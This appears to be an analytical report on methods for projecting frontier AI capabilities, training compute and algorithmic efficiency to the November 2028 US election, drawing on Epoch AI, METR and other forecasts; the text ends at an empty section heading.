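# Projecting AI capabilities to the 2028 US election: methods, sensitivity to the growth rate, and track record

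## What is projected, and how a trend is carried forward to November 2028

The computing power used to train AI models, the efficiency of the methods, and the models' results on standard tests have all grown at fairly regular rates for years. Projecting AI capabilities means estimating what these measurements will be at a later date. Governments, investors and AI companies use these estimates to decide what to build, what to fund and what to guard against.

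The question is what measurements available in December 2026 imply about the best AI models on 7 November 2028, the day of the next US presidential election. That is 704 days after 4 December 2026. The election serves only as a fixed date that nobody can move to suit a forecast.

Researchers use "frontier models" to mean models at or near the best measured performance at the time of their release. Companies also hold stronger models in-house, according to commentators cited in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most public data cover only released models, and counting the in-house ones changes both the apparent level of progress and its apparent speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier Anthropic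 document gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

### Why two years is an awkward distance

The date 704 days before 4 December 2026 is 30 December 2024. That month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated a harder set, FrontierMath Tier 4, by September 2026. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

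Models also replace one another quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. It recounts that four companies released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each briefly held top positions on benchmarks (standard tests) before the next overtook it. At that pace, no model that anyone can test in December 2026 is likely to be at the frontier on election day. A projection has to describe systems several generations on, some of whose training methods may not exist yet.

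November 2028 is near enough to plan for. 80,000 Hours expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year to 2028, and companies are already building data centres for training runs of that size. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) treats 2028 as the year in which AI, politics and public debt meet. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat AI forecasts the way defence ministries treat contingencies, preparing for them without first agreeing on the odds. They suggest naming observable triggers in advance. For instance, if AI systems start completing multiweek software projects on their own, planners should revise assumptions of slow progress. A forecast for November 2028 can also be scored fairly soon, which is useful because the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from.

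### Inputs, measured performance and practical consequences

A projection of "AI progress" may be about inputs, measured performance or practical consequences. The inputs are training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Measured performance includes benchmark percentages, composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Practical consequences are effects outside testing, such as how much work firms hand over to AI, how that changes their output, and how fast research moves.

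Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it transforms society. In their example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The paper mentions inputs only in a footnote, as a crude supplementary measure, because the same inputs can yield different capabilities and companies often keep the figures secret.

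Projecting performance from inputs is hard, mainly because there is little data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records on 62 selected systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not publish the model itself) had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The sample is incomplete, but a relation between compute and capability that rests on seven systems, none of them recent, is a weak basis for projecting to 2028.

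The link between test scores and real-world consequences is more disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post of November 2026, compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real task completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Usage data are biased by which tasks employees choose to hand over, and five months is a short series. Still, one result from METR's newest tests is consistent with his finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, while performance on tasks with checkable answers kept rising exponentially.

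Even a correct projection of AI performance can mislead about output. If a programmer spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so overall productivity rises by a factor of about 1.8. However fast the coding becomes, productivity can't more than double, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

### The arithmetic of a steady trend

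A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If X0 is its value at the start, T the number of days that pass and d the doubling time in days, then

X(T) = X0 · 2^(T/d)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log2 X(T) = log2 X0 + T/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis because exponential growth looks straight on it, and any bend means that the growth rate has changed. The simplest form of trend extrapolation fits that line to past measurements and extends it.

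Setting T to 365 turns a doubling time of d days into a yearly growth factor, 2^(365/d). Conversely, a yearly factor g corresponds to a doubling time of 365 / log2(g) days. For example, a quantity that doubles every 182.5 days doubles twice a year, so its yearly factor is 4. Over the 704 days to the election, it doubles 3.86 times and grows about 14.5-fold.

T has to start at the measurement date, not the forecast date. A result from 4 September 2026 comes 795 days before the election, 91 days more than a result from 4 December. At the same doubling time, those 91 days add half a doubling, or about 40%, to the projection.

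The formula cannot hold for long if the quantity has a ceiling. A benchmark score of 60% cannot double. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, model the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a number for how sharply scores respond to the gap between them. When C equals D the score is 50%. Now let capability rise steadily, so that α(C − D) goes from −4 to 4 in yearly steps of 2. The scores run 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%: an S-curve, produced by perfectly even progress underneath. Someone who saw only the first two years and fitted an exponential would predict 79% for the third year and more than 500% for the fourth. Someone who saw only the last two might conclude that progress had stalled. Real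 benchmarks can flatten below 100%, because some of their answer keys contain errors.

Task length has no such ceiling, and it can grow exponentially while accuracy slowly approaches 100%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) cites work by Sinha and colleagues on how this happens. Suppose a task consists of steps that succeed independently, and failing any step means failing the task. At 90% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Real tasks allow for mistakes and recovery, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same models can produce a flattening curve on a chart of accuracy and a steep line on a chart of task length.

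Equal steps along a straight line on a logarithmic axis can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

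The trend line also assumes that the tests stay the same. Costa compared seven systems on two successive versions of METR's task suite and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a wide margin of error. METR has since changed its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's latest results.

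### Continuing a curve, modelling the causes, asking forecasters

Extrapolating a trend by date is practical because it needs only dated measurements, not compute figures, but it leaves out the reasons for the growth. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive for this reason, since a slowdown in compute could slow the trend and AI's contribution to AI research could speed it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three plausible paths for progress up to 2030: it could slow or plateau, accelerate dramatically, or continue at current rates, which is the only case a fitted line describes.

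Modelling the causes means specifying how compute, research effort and AI's own contribution combine to produce progress, and then projecting each of them. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from the computing capacity of the brain and put the median arrival around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Sarma and colleagues note that small changes in the biological estimates shift Cotra's date by decades, and that independent researchers have not systematically replicated either model. Because the results depend so heavily on uncertain parameters, causal models are poorly suited to forecasting capabilities two years ahead. They are better for identifying what would have to change for progress to speed up or slow down.

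Forecasters can use information that a trend curve omits, such as a pending regulation or a chip shortage. But their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Experts also disagree with each other. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

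Crowd forecasts have done better on short, well-specified questions, and a question about AI capabilities in 2028 can be both. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists a 67% chance that AI can generate a full, high-quality film script from a prompt by early 2028, and Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives 70%.

Forecasts from separate methods have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a stronger signal. That is partly right, but survey respondents, bettors and modellers look at many of the same charts, and 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's record come from METR alone. The forecasts therefore agree partly because they draw on METR's measurements.

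### Dated statements that fall near the election

Forecasts that name the 2028 election mostly concern politics, such as AI propaganda or AI as an issue for voters. Forecasts of AI capability use other dates, a number of them close to the election. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario from April 2025 in which AI research becomes largely automated. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since modelled when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

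| Date | Statement | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | Superintelligence | AI 2027, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten | Scenario |
| March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Company target |
| Mid-2028 | Automated coder (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) | AI Futures Project | Causal model and judgement |
| During 2028 | Tasks of about a month, at 80% reliability | 80,000 Hours | Continued curve |
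| October 2028 | Capability score of about 4.4, against 2.65 for GPT-5 | Ho and colleagues | Continued curve |
| Late 2028 to early 2031 | Software tasks of a month, at 50% reliability | METR, in 2025 | Continued curve |

The rows measure different things. OpenAI's date is a goal, which the company can reach sooner by spending more or miss even if every trend continues. The reliability level also matters. 80,000 Hours puts the length of tasks that frontier models can complete in September 2026 at more than 16 hours for 50% success but only about three hours for 80%. Its projection of month-long tasks during 2028 is therefore considerably bolder than METR's projection of month-long tasks from late 2028, by more than the difference in dates suggests.

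## Projecting training compute

Training compute is the most physical of the inputs to AI progress, because somebody has to buy, house and power the chips that perform every operation. For a single training run it is the product of four factors:

C = N · P · u · t

Here N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak number of operations per second, u is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach in practice) and t is the duration in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second, running at 33% utilisation for 60 days, perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

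Researchers use the same formula to estimate the compute of past models. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", applied it where a paper gave only the hardware and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, both methods gave roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP and agreed to within about 7%. Across all models, OpenAI aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3. That is accurate enough for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but it is a large error when comparing two models released a few months apart.

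### How fast each factor has grown

Forecasters can project training compute by estimating the yearly growth rate of each factor and multiplying the rates. Epoch AI did this for the largest training runs since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
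| Utilisation | about 1.1× | 1.0–1.2 |

The product is 4.0, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by fitting a trend to total compute directly. Utilisation matters least and has the weakest data, with estimates for only 22 models.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the recent rate, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts at a factor of about 1.4 a year. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, explains that a run that takes too long loses out to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. It cites reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months.

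Epoch AI measured growth in training compute of 4.8 times a year since 2020, which includes 1.4-fold yearly growth in the duration of training runs. If durations stop growing and nothing else changes, compute would grow 4.8 / 1.4 = 3.4 times a year. That would reduce the growth projected for 2028 from 21-fold to 11-fold over 704 days. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by training across several data centres at once, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

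Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). This is an amortised cost, which counts the chips only for the part of their working life that a training run uses up. Operations per dollar have improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from developers spending more, so a projection of compute depends largely on how willing they are to keep increasing their spending.

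### The main series

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if, for instance, it is highly cited, widely used or state of the art. Epoch AI calls a model a "frontier model" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released, whether or not it performed best. The training compute of these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year.

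The rate also depends on the period and on a few unusual models. Growth in training compute among the largest models slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for 2017. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3. Compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5 times a year from 2017, because they started small, and slowed to about 5 times a year once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Over 704 days, compute grows 10-fold at a rate of 3.3 and 25-fold at a rate of 5.3, so projections from the same database can differ considerably depending on the period and models chosen.

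Epoch AI also checked how well the trend would have predicted the training compute of later models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the same rates give 4 to 8 × 10^25, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the rates come from data that include the models being predicted. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between growth rates of 3 and 7 times a year. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra still fall within the range those rates give, but that range is much wider.

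Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models in September 2025, or a doubling roughly every six months. A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI gives 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. These intervals are narrow because the estimates average growth over many years. For just the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, a period slightly longer than the one to be forecast, Epoch AI estimated 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

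### Why the 2018 trend broke

OpenAI's 2018 analysis is the best-known case of a compute trend that did not continue. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing by a factor of about 11.5 each year. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

Extending that line from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, gives 3 × 10^28 FLOP by October 2022, about 1,500 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out five months later. By July 2025 the line reaches 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, about 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on public record.

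The growth had come mostly from using more chips at once and paying for them. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the then-largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. If the cost starts at $5 million and operations per dollar improve 1.3-fold a year, increasing compute 11.5-fold a year would multiply the cost by about nine each year. Within six years it would reach $1 trillion, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware budget.

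*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long experiments could keep growing at that pace. AI Impacts, which published the analysis, cited it for the view that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade. OpenAI also named cost as an eventual limit, but thought the trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. Later data showed that the slowdown began around the time Carey's analysis came out.

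AlphaGo Zero was also a poor starting point for the projection. It lay far above the general trend, which steepened the fitted line and made projections that started from it too high. Even at 4 times a year, a growth rate that later data support, a projection from AlphaGo Zero overshoots Grok 4's training compute by a factor of 14. Projections that start from a single record-breaking model today run the same risk.

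In OpenAI's data, training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then began to grow faster. The growth rate changed again around 2018, its second change within a decade.

### What GPT-5 did to the series

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was the first GPT model trained on less compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation.

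The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from large amounts of data. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously required $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

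OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training tasks to do so while under pressure from competitors. This is an inference from public reports, and the exact compute of both models is uncertain.

Post-training compute can grow faster than pre-training compute only while it is much smaller. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute equals it after eight months, and any further scaling then adds substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Without a compute estimate for Astra, nobody outside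 OpenAI can check the prediction.

Costa's records have the same gap for every closed model of 2026, and the estimates for 2025 are often rough. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

The best models are also less and less often the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some models that continued the compute trend, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform rivals.

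Meanwhile, total spending on development kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Media reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The final training run is a small part of the total, and it is debatable what counts toward it, such as whether a smaller model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data.

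Projections of training compute also depend on how much compute developers use for inference (running the trained model), because they can partly substitute it for training. According to Epoch AI, ten times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed for the same capability by roughly a factor of ten. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. This suggests that training should keep its share of compute. So far, the two uses have received amounts of a similar order, with 60 to 80% going to inference.

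### From the largest known run to November 2028

The projection starts from Grok 4, the only candidate with a public estimate of training compute. The table uses that estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the level in December 2026 and projects it forward 704 days to the election. The lowest growth rate assumes that training runs stop getting longer.

| Growth per year | Growth over 704 days | Largest run (FLOP) | H100 chips for a 60-day run | Power |
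|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | 11-fold | 5 × 10^27 | 3.1 million | 1.5 GW |
| 4× | 15-fold | 7 × 10^27 | 4.2 million | 2.0 GW |
| 5× | 22-fold | 1.1 × 10^28 | 6.5 million | 3.1 GW |
| 6× | 32-fold | 1.6 × 10^28 | 9.3 million | 4.5 GW |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit for counting all AI chips. The table assumes 10^15 operations per second per H100 and 33% utilisation. A run of 120 days would halve the number of chips needed, as would faster, lower-precision arithmetic. The power column starts from OpenAI's fleet, which drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. It assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving by a third each year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025.

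Strictly, the projection should start in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Growth of 5 times a year from then gives 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP by the election, ten times the figure in the table. A 60-day run of that size would need about 62 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.3 to 2.5 times a year, it will reach roughly 170 to 220 million by November 2028. The run would then use around a third of the world's stock, compared with about 2.5% for the largest runs in 2025. The higher figure therefore isn't credible, and either growth since Grok 4 has been slower than 5 times a year or Grok 4 was itself above the trend.

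Epoch AI projects that the largest models will use 10^29 FLOP by 2030. If that means the start of 2030, and training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, the largest models would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in November 2028, slightly above the table's highest row. The table may well start too low, because some company has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 without disclosing it.

### Data centres, chips and money

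A model released before the election must finish training some months earlier, so most of the chips that train it must be running by about mid-2028. Large data centres take so long to build that this deadline leaves little time for new plans.

According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI listed it as the largest known AI data centre in September 2026, but by November its *Our latest work* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest. A 60-day run that used all of New Carlisle would reach 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the training compute of Grok 4. The run in the table's 5× row would need about nine sites of New Carlisle's size, or fewer than three if it lasted 120 days and used arithmetic that is twice as fast.

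Electricity seems manageable on this timescale. Epoch AI expects the power that the largest AI developers use for training and inference to grow around 2.1 times a year. A 1.1 GW site growing at that rate would draw about 4.6 GW by the election, enough for every row of the table. Companies can also spread a run over several sites. Power did constrain Epoch AI's projections for later years. The first version of the model in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, so the researchers lowered the assumed investment.

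Chips are a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. Broadcom's deliveries of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

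The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while its electricity use went from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW. The five largest developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the chips then operating. If all five grew 4 times a year and the world's stock grew 2.5 times, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028. If they grew 3 times a year, they wouldn't reach that point until after 2030. The companies' total computing power therefore can't keep growing 4 times a year until the election unless chip production speeds up. A single training run can grow faster than the company's total for a while by using a larger share of it, but this leaves less for experiments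 and paying customers.

Spending is harder to judge because plans can change within a quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion and noted that even this did not buy enough compute to meet demand. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

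The cluster needed for a 60-day run in the 5× row would cost about $190 billion, at New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing power and with operations per dollar improving at the historical rate. Epoch AI projected that the largest cluster would cost $200 billion in 2030, so investment would come close to that level about two years earlier than projected. A 120-day run would need a cluster costing about $95 billion. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, disappointing results make investors stop at clusters of around $30 billion. New Carlisle already exceeds that figure, although its cost may include more than the computing hardware that the scenario counts.

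Epoch AI judged that the plans of AI developers and chipmakers were consistent with the trend until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) similarly judged from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of capital is unlikely to be the first thing to halt growth. However, these plans depend on revenue, and Epoch AI also describes a natural way for growth to slow. As companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, their yearly revenue growth could fall from 3 times to 2 times, and later to 50% or less. If that began in 2027, companies could cancel orders for 2028, though they would probably finish the buildings already under way.

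### How predictable compute still is

The total supply of AI computing power is the easiest input to project two years ahead. Analysts can count chip sales, read financial filings and watch construction by satellite, and factories can't change their output quickly. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive signal, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published with the scenario in April 2025, has held up so far. It assumed a world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and growth of 2.25 times a year, which gives about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 16 million were in operation.

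The size of the largest training run is less certain. Starting from Grok 4 and applying the slowest growth rate in the table gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP in November 2028. Starting from a run on the scale of New Carlisle and applying the fastest rate gives 4 × 10^28, eight times as much. Much of that gap comes from uncertainty about the size of the largest run of 2026, which better forecasting methods can't reduce.

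The compute used to train the best-performing model is the hardest of the three to project and the most relevant to capabilities. OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 using a smaller training run than its previous one, so someone who had correctly forecast the growth of its chip fleet would still have been wrong about the compute in its flagship model. Forecasting 2028 also requires guessing how companies will divide their chips among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers, and how much performance they will get from each unit of compute. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, is an attempt to account for this second unknown.

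## Projecting algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, let F(s, t) be the least training compute that reaches a score s with the methods known at time t. The efficiency gain between two dates is then

G = F(s, t0) / F(s, t1)

If reaching a given score took 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and 10^23 in 2025, G is 10. Effective compute is C · G, where C is the compute a developer actually uses. A developer who uses 5 times as much compute as a year ago, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, has 15 times the effective compute. Matching the new model with last year's methods would have taken 15 times last year's compute.

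The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead, because better training data also lowers the compute needed, and most estimates can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Faster or cheaper chips don't count as software progress, since they don't change the number of operations needed.

### Retraining to a fixed score

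Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the definition directly. They trained image-recognition models from scratch and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's score of 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

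Small choices, such as how long the old model was trained, affect the measured gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the target score matters too. Better algorithms seem to contribute little when an old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but they seem to contribute nearly everything when the target is so hard that an old model may not reach it at almost any amount of compute.

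Cotra's well-known Biological Anchors forecast took these results as its main evidence on algorithmic progress and assumed that compute requirements would halve only every two to three and a half years. Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that underestimating this rate may have made her median date more than a decade too late.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining the largest language models of each year would be far too expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead inferred the gain from published results. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data used to train it:

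L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants.

They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow each year even when the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y0)), D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y0))

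Here Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are the growth rates to estimate. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. If effective size and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

The researchers collected 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14), or a gain of about 3 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

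The equation assumes that everyone publishing at the same time has equally good methods. Companies with more compute may also have better methods, so the fit can attribute progress to the wrong cause. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to 1.5 to 64 times a year, though the central estimate stayed the same. The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it excludes the gains from reasoning models.

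### Comparing models on a common capability scale

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, using the capability scores that they had derived from many benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is now a model's capability score, F its training compute and b the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same.

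To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score and found that the remainder, b, had risen by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

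Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so on these figures better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement. But the result depends heavily on k, which appears in the exponent. The estimated gain is 4 times a year using LLaMA 2 alone and 20 times using LLaMA 3.1 alone. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year.

Other ways of analysing the same data don't narrow the estimate much. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 times a year, but this is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, which gave a median of 10 and individual results between 2 and 400. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short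 periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, which as a monthly trend would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

Some estimates agree more closely, though they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists the 8-month halving time alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold efficiency gain per year and a price study's finding of a threefold gain. The price study measured the falling cost of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Training and running a model can become more efficient at different rates, so the price study's agreement with the training estimates may be partly a coincidence.

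### Catching up with a known level

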